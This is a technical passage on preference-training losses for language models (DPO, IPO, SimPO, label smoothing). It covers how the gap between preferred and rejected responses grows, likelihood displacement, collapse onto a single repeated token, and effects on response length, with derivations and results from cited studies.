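Label smoothing treats every label as if it had a small probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. Applied to DPO, it gives a loss known as cDPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log \sigma(\beta\Delta) - \varepsilon \log \sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

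Its force simplifies to $\beta\,[\sigma(-\beta\Delta) - \varepsilon]$, which is DPO's force minus a constant. The same change works for SimPO.

The table compares the forces on two 100-token responses to which the reference model assigns equal probability. The settings are $\beta = 0.1$ for DPO, $\delta = 1$, $\tau = 0.1$, and $\beta = 1$ with $\gamma = 0.7$ for SimPO.

| Loss | Force at gap 0.5 | at gap 10 | at gap 50 | Force reaches zero at |
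|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.0007 | never |
| DPO, smoothing 0.05 | 0.044 | 0.022 | −0.0043 | 29.4 |
| Hinge, without SFT term | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| IPO | 9 | −10 | −90 | 5 |
| SimPO | 0.0067 | 0.0065 | 0.0055 | never |
| SimPO, smoothing 0.05 | 0.0062 | 0.0060 | 0.0050 | 364 |

Only the change along each row is meaningful, because multiplying a loss by a constant rescales its whole row. SimPO's push hardly weakens because it depends on the gap per token, and a gap of 50 over 100 tokens is only 0.5 per token. IPO strongly pushes the two responses back together when their gap exceeds the target.

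The losses also differ on pairs that the model ranks wrongly. DPO's force never exceeds $\beta$, while IPO's grows in proportion to the distance from the target. Stronger forces can raise ranking accuracy. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) trained small adapters with a required margin of 1 on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, whose answers come from other models. Ranking accuracy was 71.6% with the logistic loss, 94.5% with a squared loss and 99.7% with a cubed hinge loss. However, stronger forces can also let a mislabelled pair dominate an update.

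### How the gap changes during training

In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) consider a model with only two possible answers and training steps so small that the gap, which they call the margin, changes continuously. The force is then the margin's rate of change, $d\Delta/dt$, with the learning rate absorbed into the unit of time.

For DPO, the solution approaches

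$$\Delta(t) \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\log(\beta^2 t).$$

The gap grows ever more slowly but has no limit. At $\beta = 0.1$, each tenfold increase in training time adds about 23.

For IPO, Xu and colleagues multiply the loss by $\tau^2$, which changes the speed but not the target. The gap then settles exponentially:

$$\Delta(t) = \frac{1}{2\tau} + \Big(\Delta(0) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)e^{-2\tau^2 t}.$$

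A fixed offset such as SimPO's $\gamma$ does not bound the gap, because the loss keeps pushing the two responses apart however large the gap becomes. Adding an offset $m$ to DPO is equivalent to starting ordinary DPO with a gap smaller by $m/\beta$.

Label smoothing does create a resting point, where $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ equals $\varepsilon$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$,

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon} = 10 \times \log 19 \approx 29.4.$$

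The loss widens the gap between the two responses until it reaches 29.4, and narrows it if it goes higher. That limit still allows a large gap, since at 29.4 training has multiplied the odds between the two responses by about six trillion. Smoothing of 0.01 moves the resting point to 46, and smoothing of 0.1 moves it to 22.

The results in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) fit the claim that a fixed offset changes little. The team trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback, whose answers came from other models. Adding an offset of 1 to DPO left ranking accuracy on test pairs at 71.2%. A reward model scored the resulting answers above plain DPO's in 54.9% of comparisons. That figure was 61.3% when each pair's offset was the difference between the quality scores of its two answers.

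Offsets can also destabilise training. In another version, Chittepu and colleagues set each pair's offset to the model's current margin on a weaker preference. Because that margin had no upper limit, the loss fluctuated rapidly and could explode. They had to cap the offsets and compute them from a slowly updated copy of the model.

### The gaps in real runs

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with $\beta = \tau = 0.1$ on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. They generated the pairs themselves but do not name the model they used. In some runs they flipped a tenth of the labels, which lowers the margin at which IPO is predicted to settle from 5 to 4.

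| Problems | DPO | IPO | DPO, 10% flipped | IPO, 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 465 | 0.4 | 44 | 1.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 257 | 8.5 | 41 | 7.1 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 160 | 1.1 | 46 | 0.3 |

DPO's final gap was much larger than IPO's on all six other models, ranging from 204 to 629 compared with 0.5 to 7.2 for IPO. IPO's gap stayed small but did not reliably reach its target. DPO's gap also varied widely between random seeds, from 152 to 2,219 after 1,000 steps.

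The logarithm poorly predicts how far DPO will widen the gap in practice. At a gap of 465, the factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ is about $6 \times 10^{-21}$, so a pair that far apart has almost no effect on its own gap. Much of the growth probably came from training on other pairs, which updates the same weights. The Adam optimiser may also have contributed, because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so its steps need not shrink when the gradients do.

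Flipped labels bound DPO's gap, as label smoothing does, because on average both methods push the responses apart with the same force. To make the formula match the numbers, Xu and colleagues replace $\beta$ with a fitted constant. On 500 MATH problems, they fitted it as $\beta/4.4$ in the run with clean labels and used the same value for the other runs.

| Labels flipped | Formula with β = 0.1 | Formula with fitted constant | Observed gap |
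|---|---|---|---|
| none | no limit | no limit | 1,041 |
| 5% | 29 | 130 | 114 |
| 10% | 22 | 97 | 97 |
| 20% | 14 | 61 | 64 |

The fitted formula comes within about 14% of every observed value, but the constant rises to about $\beta/1.9$ on the larger datasets, and Xu and colleagues cannot yet predict its value. A developer can use the formula to tell which of two settings will give the smaller gap, but not to choose a particular gap in advance.

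This result suggests that a scorer's random mistakes may restrain DPO on a model's own samples. Consistent mistakes, such as always preferring longer answers, would not, because they all push in the same direction. Random mistakes would also fail to restrain DPO if the model memorised the wrong labels. Label smoothing avoids that problem because it gives every pair both labels.

The formula was much less accurate for SimPO with label smoothing. Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on UltraFeedback with a smoothing of 0.05. The formula predicted a final gap of 29, but the actual gap was 832. They attribute the difference to the fitted constant, but the units may also matter. SimPO averages over tokens, so at their settings the loss stops pushing the responses apart at a gap of about 30 per token, or 3,000 in total for two 100-token answers. If 832 is a total over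 all tokens, the gap was probably still well short of that point when training ended.

Across the sweep, the final gap fell from 1,605 to 341 as smoothing increased from 0.01 to 0.2. The gap would also be smaller after a fixed number of steps if the loss pushed the responses apart more weakly, so these runs are not good evidence that the gap had stopped growing.

### What the two-answer theory leaves out

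If a model has only two possible answers, their probabilities add up to one, so widening the gap always makes the preferred answer more likely and likelihood displacement cannot occur. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can widen without the preferred response becoming more likely when the two responses' gradients are closely aligned and probability moves to other answers.

They also ran DPO with 2, 4, 8 and 16 sampled answers per prompt. The gap kept growing in every case, but with 8 answers a straight line fitted the growth better than a logarithm did. These runs did not test what happened to the preferred answers.

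The theory also treats each pair in isolation. In a real run, the few pairs the model still ranks badly come to dominate DPO's updates, and those updates can undo progress on other pairs. Xu and colleagues followed 50 difficult pairs while giving the rejected response 0.8 of its usual weight. In 43 of them, the gap rose above 100 and later fell back below 100.

### Instruction following

Xu and colleagues then compared the losses on IFEval, which checks, without a judge model, whether answers obey explicit instructions. The training pairs came from UltraFeedback. The scores are percentages, averaged over five seeds for the preference losses.

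| Loss | Gap bounded in theory | DeepSeek-R1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO, smoothing 0.05 | yes | 66.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 |
| SimPO | no | 66.5 | 60.9 | 73.9 |
| DPO | no | 65.1 | 60.6 | 71.9 |
| DPO with smoothing | yes | 64.1 | 59.8 | 70.6 |
| IPO | yes | 64.2 | 59.7 | 70.3 |
| SFT | – | 63.1 | 59.8 | 70.3 |

Smoothing improved SimPO on all three models, although the gain on the DeepSeek model was within the noise. It made DPO worse on all three. Xu and colleagues suggest that DPO's frozen reference model already bounds the gap, but this is hard to reconcile with their own runs, where DPO's gap reached hundreds. IPO barely improved on SFT. Bounding the gap therefore did not reliably improve answers, and none of these scores measures variety or repetition.

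The researchers also trained the models on pairs of mathematics solutions labelled on-policy. For the DeepSeek model, SimPO ranked 72.4% of test pairs correctly, DPO 47.0% and IPO 43.8%. If this test compares raw probabilities, as their main accuracy test does, it favours SimPO, which trains on those probabilities directly, while DPO and IPO train on how much they have changed from the reference model's. For example, a correct solution that starts 20 units behind an incorrect one is still 15 behind when IPO reaches its target of 5.

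### Uniform margins between near-identical answers

A model's own samples are often very similar, so a margin that suits two different answers may be too large for two paraphrases. Mohri and Zhong argue that preference losses need a margin, but not the same one for every pair.

Their case for a margin starts from two responses so similar that any network gives them almost equal scores. A model that ranks them wrongly then has nearly the lowest loss any model could achieve, so a low loss does not guarantee the right order. Requiring a margin closes this loophole. But a large uniform margin forces the model to exaggerate differences between near-synonyms. Mohri and Zhong therefore propose SA-DPO, which makes the offset proportional to the semantic distance $D$ between the responses:

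$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SA-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\Delta - \kappa\, D(y_w, y_l)\big).$$

In a test on 100 synthetic pairs of near-identical sentences, Llama-3-8B trained by DPO stalled at a loss of 0.17 and a margin of about 1.7, while SA-DPO reached a loss of 0.003 and a margin of about 6.3. Standard DPO has no offset to relax, so this result does not show that uniform margins cause harm. The two loss functions are almost the same when the distance is close to zero, so something else must explain the difference in results. SA-DPO also pushed the near-identical sentences further apart, which is the opposite of what its rationale suggests.

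The comparison on UltraFeedback is more informative. Mohri and Zhong gave SimPO a fixed margin of 0.7 and scaled SA-DPO's offsets to the same average. On the fifth of test pairs with the most similar responses, ranking accuracy was 59.0% for DPO, 65.0% for SimPO and 70.0% for SA-DPO. Scaling the margin appears to help, but a uniform margin also did better than no margin. Unlike the other two, SimPO averages over response length and uses no reference model, so the margin may not explain its results.

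An automatic judge preferred SA-DPO's answers to DPO's in 58.5% of comparisons on 200 prompts. The training pairs again came from a fixed dataset, so SA-DPO remains untested on a model's own samples.

The argument applies more strongly to IPO than to a soft offset. An offset of 0.7 only raises DPO's initial force from $0.5\beta$ to $0.67\beta$, whereas IPO pulls every pair towards the same gap, even if the responses differ by one word. The whole gap must then come from the few tokens where they differ and the tokens that follow.

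### Why a bounded gap does not guarantee a stable model

Both probabilities can fall a long way before the gap between them reaches its limit, as with the finite target in reward distillation. Limiting the gap therefore doesn't necessarily prevent large changes in the model.

Suppose a model has one adjustable weight, and raising it by 1 raises the preferred response's log-probability by 10 and the rejected response's by 11. Two near-identical responses could easily behave this way. Training can then widen the gap in favor of the preferred response only by lowering the weight. Reaching IPO's target gap of 5 means lowering the weight by 5, which reduces the preferred response's log-probability by 50 and the rejected one's by 55. DPO with smoothing would reduce them by about 294 and 324 before stopping. Either limit reduces the damage, since DPO without smoothing would never stop, but a fall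 of 50 already makes the preferred response practically impossible.

The gradient condition that governs displacement under DPO still applies when the limit changes. For losses based on total log-probabilities, the force only multiplies $\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$. While the force is positive, the sign of this difference determines whether the preferred response becomes more or less likely, and the size of the force affects only how fast. The rejected response can also become more likely, if $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_l\|^2$. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* reports runs on fixed pairs of Reddit summaries in which both responses became more likely in one case and less likely in another, while the margin grew in both. If the rejected response is harmful, the loss can therefore improve while the model becomes more likely to produce that response.

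SimPO's length averaging does change the condition, so that the preferred response loses probability only if $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$ multiplied by $|y_l|/|y_w|$. A fall is therefore more likely when the rejected response is shorter than the preferred one and less likely when it is longer, which should help with many of the pairs that Razin and colleagues found most prone to displacement. SimPO also has no reference model to keep the policy near its starting point, and Xu and colleagues measured 82 times as much drift from that point as under DPO.

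The best direct evidence that the gap can widen without the preferred response becoming more probable still comes from DPO, which sets no limit on the gap. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports another case of displacement and squeezing, in Pythia-410M trained on Anthropic's fixed comparisons of other models' answers.

Output can also drift under a bounded loss. Zhao and colleagues used one, the hinge loss, to train a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarise Reddit posts from human comparisons of other models' summaries. The ranking loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer. When the model was instead trained on its own samples, ranked by a separate model, training converged reliably, though the average summary still grew from 24 to 38 words.

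Both versions included an SFT term, so neither that term nor the hinge's limit was enough to stabilise length on the outside text. The same loss behaved differently on the two kinds of data, which Zhao and colleagues suspect is because the other models' summaries were too unlike their own model's output.

IPO and smoothed DPO limit the gap between the two responses only relative to the current reference model. If the developer replaces the reference after each round, the gap can grow by the full limit again in the next round.

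## How a ranking loss can end in one repeated token

In the most extreme preference-training runs, nearly all the probability that the responses lose goes to one meaningless token. Li and colleagues give the fullest account of this failure, in which their Llama-2-7B ended up writing little but "textt". They trained only on fixed preference data, never on a model's own samples. Their two datasets were 5,383 lists of four driving decisions, ranked by how severe the physical consequences would be, and UltraFeedback, whose answers came from many other models. Their explanation depends on the form of the loss, so it may also apply to training on a model's own samples, but they did not test this.

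Their main loss gives each response a score $s(y)$, its average log-probability per token, and uses no reference model. For a pair it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_w) - s(y_l)]\big),$$

which is SimPO without its target margin. For a list of four, the model has to prefer the best response to the other three, then the second-best to the remaining two, and finally the third to the last. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.12 on UltraFeedback and between 0.12 and 0.40 on the driving lists, far below the 2 to 2.5 they used for SimPO itself.

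The driving run took 504 steps, or three passes through the data. By then the model ranked unseen lists almost perfectly, while 96% of its samples were repetitive or nearly empty. The researchers also measured how much probability tokens other than "textt" had lost at each position of the rejected responses, and found that 89% of it had gone to "textt".

### A shift that both responses share

Training changes the hidden vector from which the model computes all its logits. The change at position $t$, written $\Delta h_t$, splits into two parts:

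$$\Delta h_t = \bar{b} + r_t.$$

The shared shift $\bar{b}$ is the average change over all positions in a set of rejected responses, usually 80, and $r_t$ is the remainder at each position. Li and colleagues also computed the average change for each response separately, and its median cosine similarity with $\bar{b}$ exceeded 0.97 in all six runs they checked. If training changed each position in its own way, $\bar{b}$ would be close to zero. Preferred and rejected responses also moved in nearly the same direction, with cosines between 0.83 and 0.996.

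The researchers added the shift to the hidden vectors of the untrained base model and rescored unseen responses to see how it affects the loss. The table gives the change in log-probability per token in nats (natural-log units). A drop of 15 nats divides a probability by about 3.3 million.

| Run | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, driving lists, Llama-2-7B | −65.1 | −65.2 |
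| Per-token ranking, UltraFeedback, Llama-2-7B | −14.5 | −15.2 |
| Per-token ranking, UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B | −29.2 | −30.1 |
| SimPO, UltraFeedback, Llama-2-7B | −0.23 | −0.26 |
| DPO, UltraFeedback, Llama-2-7B | −0.005 | −0.013 |

In the second row, the 14.5 nats that both responses lose cancel in the loss, which changes only through the remaining 0.7.

The same cancellation appears in the gradient. A small shared shift $\delta$ changes a response's score by $g_y \cdot \delta$, where $g_y$ is the score's gradient with respect to the hidden vector, averaged over positions. The difference between two scores changes by $(g_{y_w} - g_{y_l}) \cdot \delta$. Averaged over the data, the loss responds to a small shift along only one direction. Llama-2-7B's hidden vector has 4,096 dimensions, so the loss barely constrains the other 4,095. In the four collapsing runs that Li and colleagues measured,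 the cosine between the shift and that one direction was at most 0.16.

Cancellation explains why little holds the shift back, but not why it starts. It starts partly because ordinary fine-tuning already creates a shift. When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B by SFT alone on the preferred driving decisions, the shift reached a length of 56, compared with about 92 in the collapsing run, and was almost identical for both responses. But it raised no token's logit by more than 3.4. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports a similar constant shift in the middle layers of models fine-tuned on narrow topics, which appears even when the models process unrelated web text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of it.

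A ranking loss is another reason the shift may favour one token. Raising the probability of any token outside the rejected response lowers that response's probability, and a shift shared across positions does this at every position at once. The preferred response's probability falls too, because the gradients of the two responses are coupled, as *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* describes.

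### When one token overtakes the rest

A growing shift can leave the output almost unchanged for a long time. On UltraFeedback, Llama-2-7B collapsed onto the token "Conf". At a typical position, the base model's top token started with a logit about 17.5 higher than that of "Conf", which made it some 40 million times as probable. A shift that raises "Conf" by 10 relative to the top token still leaves it 1,800 times less probable, but a shift of 20 makes it 12 times more probable.

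Li and colleagues define the dose as the gain divided by the initial gap. Once the dose exceeds 1, the shift alone is enough to rank the token first. In 510 snapshots from ten base models that collapsed, they never found the token ranked first at more than half of positions while the median dose was below 1. In seven of nine closely tracked models, the token went from ranking first at under 10% of positions to ranking first at more than half within 100 steps.

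The threshold is partly a matter of definition, since a dose of 1 is the point where the shift suffices. Position-specific changes could still have caused the takeover at a lower dose, but they never did. A dose above 1 does not guarantee collapse. In Llama-3.2-3B, the dose for the subword "e" reached 2.75, but that token led at only 29% of positions and the samples stayed nearly as fluent as the base model's.

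The shift raises tokens with long output vectors most, and in many models the tokens with the longest vectors are rare. Most of the winning tokens in the driving runs were in the top 1% by vector length and never occur in WikiText-103, a corpus of about 100 million tokens. A winning token doesn't have to be rare, though, since "Conf" is an ordinary token. The winning tokens typically started 17 to 39 nats behind the base model's most likely tokens, which distinguishes this failure from squeezing, where probability moves to tokens that are already likely.

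### Four tests of the cause

Li and colleagues tested whether the shift causes the collapse by keeping it, hiding it, injecting it and removing it.

Adding only the shift $\bar{b}$ to the base model's hidden vectors, without the position-specific changes, made the winning token rank first at nearly every position of the rejected responses, more often than in the fully trained model. The position-specific changes alone rarely did this, so they partly counteract the shift.

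To hide the shift during training, the researchers subtracted $\bar{b}$ from the hidden vectors before scoring the rejected responses, and blocked gradients through the subtracted vector. Aiming the shift at one token then no longer lowered the rejected scores. In the main driving run, the shift kept most of its length but turned away from individual tokens, and no token came to dominate. This is the most important of the four tests because it intervenes while the model is learning, whereas the others manipulate a finished shift.

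When the researchers injected the learned shift into an untrained base model, the winning token dominated its answers to every unseen prompt. Random vectors of the same length had no such effect. When the researchers first removed the part of the shift that pointed at the winning token, the model collapsed onto a different one, so blocking a single token is not a reliable fix.

They also subtracted the shift's effect on the logits while the collapsed driving model generated text by always choosing the most likely token. Subtracting half of the effect reduced broken answers on 60 unseen prompts from 100% to none, and subtracting all of it left 7% broken. Lowering only the logit of "textt" left 22% broken. The corrected model wrote normal text but did not use the required answer format, which it had never learned.

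### How widely the collapse occurs

Li and colleagues repeated the driving experiment on 17 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, training some for up to six times as many steps. Fourteen models collapsed. In twelve of these, a single token took most of the lost probability, while the other two, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B, mostly cycled through forms of "collision" or "crash". The remaining three models did not collapse, but the researchers trained only Llama-3.2-3B for six times the usual number of steps, and trained Phi-3-mini and Gemma-2-2B for three times.

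The count includes three models whose text was mostly intact. In Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, one token took about 88% or more of the lost probability at positions in the rejected responses, but the usual repetition count flagged only 8% to 21% of freely generated samples. Most samples from the other eleven models broke down.

Llama-2-7B also collapsed when the researchers trained all its weights at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The adapter runs used $10^{-5}$, and that higher rate could be a competing explanation for their collapse, because SimPO can produce incoherent or repetitive text at $10^{-5}$ when all weights are trained. The researchers had predicted from two earlier runs that the $10^{-6}$ run would collapse between steps 200 and 300, and it collapsed at step 250. The onset depended on the sum of the learning rates over all steps, so a lower rate may only delay collapse.

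Repeating the main setting on each dataset with two more random seeds produced the same winning tokens. Every other setting used one seed. Most of the models had no instruction training before the experiment, but one that did, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, collapsed within the usual 504 steps. As of December 2026, no other group appears to have repeated the study.

### How far each loss keeps pushing

The losses differ in how large a gap they require before their push fades. In a logistic loss, the push falls to about 1% of its initial strength when the quantity inside $\sigma$ reaches 5. Li and colleagues call the gap per token at that point the loss's demand. With 182 tokens per response, the average in their UltraFeedback pairs, it is

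$$\underbrace{\frac{5}{0.12} \approx 42}_{\text{per-token ranking}} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{5 + 1}{2.5} = 2.4}_{\text{SimPO}} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{5}{0.1 \times 182} \approx 0.3}_{\text{DPO}}$$

nats per token. The extra 1 for SimPO is its target margin. A demand of 42 requires the preferred response's tokens to be, on average, about $10^{18}$ times as probable as the rejected response's. Since a probability cannot exceed one, nearly all of that gap has to come from making the rejected response less likely.

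The table compares the losses on the same UltraFeedback pairs. The starting model is Llama-2-7B unless the row lists another. Where a cell has two values, the first is for the usual training length and the second is for three times that length. The win rate is the share of 300 unseen prompts on which a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored the trained model's sample higher than the starting model's.

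| Loss | Demand | Dose | Repetitive or near-empty samples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 42 | 1.92 / – | 99% / – | 25% / – |
| Per-token ranking with reference model | 42 | 1.91 / 4.53 | 99% / 99% | 26% / 17% |
| SimPO, adapter | 2.4 | 0.29 / 0.53 | 0.7% / 28% | 7% / 6% |
| SimPO, all weights | 2.4 | 0.33 / 1.29 | 0.7% / 80% | 10% / 7% |
| SimPO, all weights, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4 | 0.52 / 1.30 | 30% / 86% | 13% / 3% |
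| SimPO, all weights, Llama-3-8B after SFT | 3.0 | 0.15 / 0.19 | 1.3% / 0% | 63% / 34% |
| DPO, adapter | 0.3 | 0.08 / 0.12 | 3% / 1% | 68% / 66% |

DPO is the only loss in the table that stayed stable at both lengths. Its reference model doesn't seem to explain this, because adding one to the per-token ranking loss changed almost nothing. The reference model's log-probabilities are constants, so an equal fall in the log-probabilities of both responses still cancels out of the loss.

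Li and colleagues attribute DPO's stability to the small margin its loss requires. Averaging over 182 tokens with $\beta = 0.12$ is roughly equivalent to summing over them with $\beta = 0.0007$, which is about 150 times smaller than DPO's usual value.

Demand does not fully explain the results. The researchers ran DPO with $\beta$ as low as 0.0003, which gives a demand of about 92 nats, and the dose still stayed below 1, so summing over tokens seems to offer some protection too. SimPO's dose passed 1 in the longer runs, although its demand is far below the initial gap of 17.5 nats. A low demand slows the growth of the shift but does not set a firm limit on it.

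Averaging over tokens does not always cause harm. *SimPO* (2024) tested DPO with length averaging at ordinary settings and found that it clearly helped in one case, where the preference data had a strong length bias, but did not consistently help elsewhere.

### Strings of unrelated words

SimPO damaged the base models well before their outputs collapsed into one repeated token. After adapter training of the usual length, under 1% of samples were repetitive or nearly empty, yet the win rate was only 7%. The samples were strings of unrelated words, with a perplexity of roughly 22 to 74 under the base model.

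The shared shift does not explain this failure. When the researchers added SimPO's shift to the base model, the perplexity of its samples stayed at about 1.8, and the failed samples fell into ordinary loops. The lost probability had instead spread thinly over many unlikely tokens. *Stable Preference Optimization* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also describes probability moving from preferred responses to text unlike anything in the training data.

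Li and colleagues did not see one token take over when they started from an SFT checkpoint of Llama-3-8B and used the settings that SimPO's developers published for it. After the usual training length, the reward model scored the new samples higher on 63% of prompts. After three times that length, the figure was 34%, and the samples' perplexity under the SFT model had risen from about 4 to 47.

The SFT stage may not deserve all the credit, because the training also differed. The run from the SFT checkpoint used batches of 128 pairs instead of 32 and a learning rate of $6 \times 10^{-7}$ instead of $10^{-6}$. Ignoring warm-up and decay, even its longer version had less than half the summed learning rate of the base models' usual SimPO run that trained all weights. The researchers' calculation suggests that SFT would delay a takeover rather than prevent it. When they took the shift from the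 collapsed Llama-3.1 run and added it to the SFT checkpoint, the dose was 1.12, slightly below the 1.27 they measured on Llama-3-8B.

### Better ranking and worse text

Models that ranked responses more accurately tended to write worse text. Across 17 Llama-2-7B runs on UltraFeedback, the rank correlation between accuracy on unseen pairs and win rate was −0.78 with Skywork as the reward model and −0.79 with ArmoRM.

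Much of this correlation comes from a difference between groups of methods. Five runs, three with DPO and two with a strong SFT term, ranked 63% to 64% of pairs correctly and won on 64% to 68% of prompts. Eleven others ranked 67% to 76% correctly and won on only 6% to 26%. Within those eleven, the rounded figures give a correlation of only about −0.3. The judges are also unreliable on broken text. On 45% of prompts, ArmoRM preferred the samples of a run that had collapsed onto the space character.

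A comparison within one method is more convincing. Of the two SimPO runs that started from the SFT checkpoint, the longer one had higher ranking accuracy (75%, against 67% for the shorter run), but its win rate was lower by almost half. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) had earlier found the same pattern with DPO in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, where they trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's fixed comparisons of other models' answers. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. As the weights moved further from their starting point, accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving.

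A likely reason, suggested by *Preference learning made easy* (2025), is that ranking accuracy gives full weight to pairs of responses even if the model almost never writes them. A developer should therefore not choose a checkpoint by ranking accuracy alone.

### Penalising the shift

The shift in logits can give an earlier warning than the ranking metrics, and measuring it requires only the starting model and a later checkpoint. In seven of nine models, the token that the model ended up repeating was among the eight with the largest logit gains before it took over, in one case 1,200 steps before. Li and colleagues found this by looking back at finished runs, so they have not shown how often monitoring the shift would raise false alarms.

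Their remedy hides the shift from the rejected side of the loss, as in the causal test, and adds one or both of these penalties:

$$\lambda_{\text{norm}}\,\|\bar{b}\| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda_{\text{loud}}\;\kappa \log \sum_v e^{(W\bar{b})_v/\kappa}.$$

The first keeps the shift short. In the second, $(W\bar{b})_v$ is how much the shift raises token $v$'s logit. The whole expression is a smooth version of the largest such increase, and $\kappa$ sets the smoothness. It allows a long shift if no token's logit rises much. On the driving lists, the remedy also includes an SFT term on the preferred response.

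The researchers compared it with other remedies on Llama-2-7B, over three times the usual number of steps.

| Added to the ranking loss | Lost probability taken by one token | Repetitive or near-empty samples |
|---|---|---|
| SFT term | 71% | 2% |
| N-DPO's penalty | 78% | 18% |
| DPO-Positive's penalty | 81% | 24% |
| SFT term, hidden shift and second penalty | 20% | 6–12% |

With the full remedy, the token that gained most was an ordinary one, and ranking accuracy barely changed. The same approach kept any one token from dominating in Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. But the SFT term alone left the fewest broken samples. The SFT term protects positions inside the preferred answer, and the dominant token moves to positions after the answer ends, which normal sampling rarely reaches.

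The SFT term also accounts for nearly all the gain in judged quality on UltraFeedback. The win rate was 64% with that term alone, 65% with the full remedy, and 17% with the shift hidden and the second penalty added but no SFT term. For a developer who mainly wants good answers, DPO at its usual $\beta$ or an SFT term is simpler and did as well. Penalising the shift makes more sense when the task needs the high-demand loss, for example to learn the order of all four responses in a list.

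The comparison is harsh on N-DPO, which Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, designed for much gentler training. Its penalty keeps the sum of the two responses' length-averaged probabilities, written $\bar\pi$, close to its starting value:

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)^2.$$

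Im and colleagues used a per-token $\beta$ of 1 or 3 in their final runs, which corresponds to a demand of 5 or 1.7 nats respectively, and started from instruction-tuned models. On UltraFeedback, N-DPO gave better answers than DPO on all three models they tested.

They also found that a few tokens caused much of the displacement under DPO. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, while that of the worst-affected token in a response typically fell by about 10. This is consistent with the first table, where the shared shift has a tiny effect under DPO. The shift explains how a ranking loss can end in one repeated token, but ordinary likelihood displacement under DPO probably has other causes.

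The penalties also fell short in longer training. When the two OLMo models were trained six times as long as usual, penalizing only the largest logit gain moved the collapse to a related token. Penalizing the shift's length as well removed the dominant token, but about half of the lost probability then went to punctuation and the end-of-text token.

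## Responses that end too early or never end

A small change in the end token's probability can change the length of responses a great deal.

Suppose a model ends its response with a probability of 0.5% at every token. The average length is then 1/0.005, or 200 tokens. If training raises the probability to 2%, the average falls to 50, and the share of responses that run past 200 tokens drops from 37% to under 2%. The other tokens together lose only about 1.5% of their probability, so a score averaged over tokens barely changes.

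In a real model, the probability of ending the response is close to zero in mid-sentence and high where an answer could reasonably stop. Answers get cut off if this probability rises in mid-sentence and run on if it falls at the natural stopping points. For example, a model that stops after each paragraph with probability 0.5 writes two paragraphs on average, and one that stops with probability 0.1 writes ten.

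### How a rejected response changes the ending probability

A preference loss can raise the probability of the end token without training on it. Suppose that at one position in a long rejected response, the model assigns probability 0.90 to the response's next token, 0.005 to the end token and 0.095 to everything else. Training lowers the rejected token's probability to 0.60. The remaining probability grows from 0.10 to 0.40, and if the other tokens keep their proportions, the end token rises from 0.005 to 0.02. A real update favours tokens that are already likely, so the end token gains most where stopping was already plausible, for instance after a full stop.

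A rejected response of 250 tokens contains 249 places where this can happen and one place, its own ending, where the loss lowers the end token directly. The preferred response has the opposite effect at each of its tokens. A simple model shows which effect wins. Let the ending probability be the same at every position, $h_0$ before training and $h$ after it, and ignore all other changes. For responses of $n_w$ and $n_l$ tokens, including the end token, the gap between the two summed log-ratios is

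$$(n_w - n_l)\,\log\frac{1-h}{1-h_0}.$$

The two end tokens cancel, leaving only the difference in length. If the preferred response is shorter, raising $h$ widens the gap, so DPO pushes towards earlier endings, and towards later ones if it is longer.

Averaging over tokens changes the size of this push but keeps its direction. The gap between the two averages is

$$\Big(\frac{1}{n_w} - \frac{1}{n_l}\Big)\log\frac{h\,(1-h_0)}{h_0\,(1-h)}.$$

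The table compares a 50-token response with a 250-token one. Each entry is the change in the response's log-probability, either summed over its tokens or averaged per token.

| Change in the model | Sum, short | Sum, long | Average, short | Average, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token's log-probability falls by 0.02 | −1 | −5 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Ending probability rises from 0.5% to 2% | +0.64 | −2.40 | +0.013 | −0.010 |

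In the first row, a uniform decline widens the summed gap by 4 if the short response is preferred and narrows it by 4 if the long one is, although their relative quality has not changed. The averages stay equal. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, gives this length effect as its reason for averaging DPO's log-ratios, with $\beta = 5$. This is equivalent to a summed $\beta$ of 0.1 on a 50-token response and 0.02 on a 250-token one, so each token of a long response gets a weaker push.

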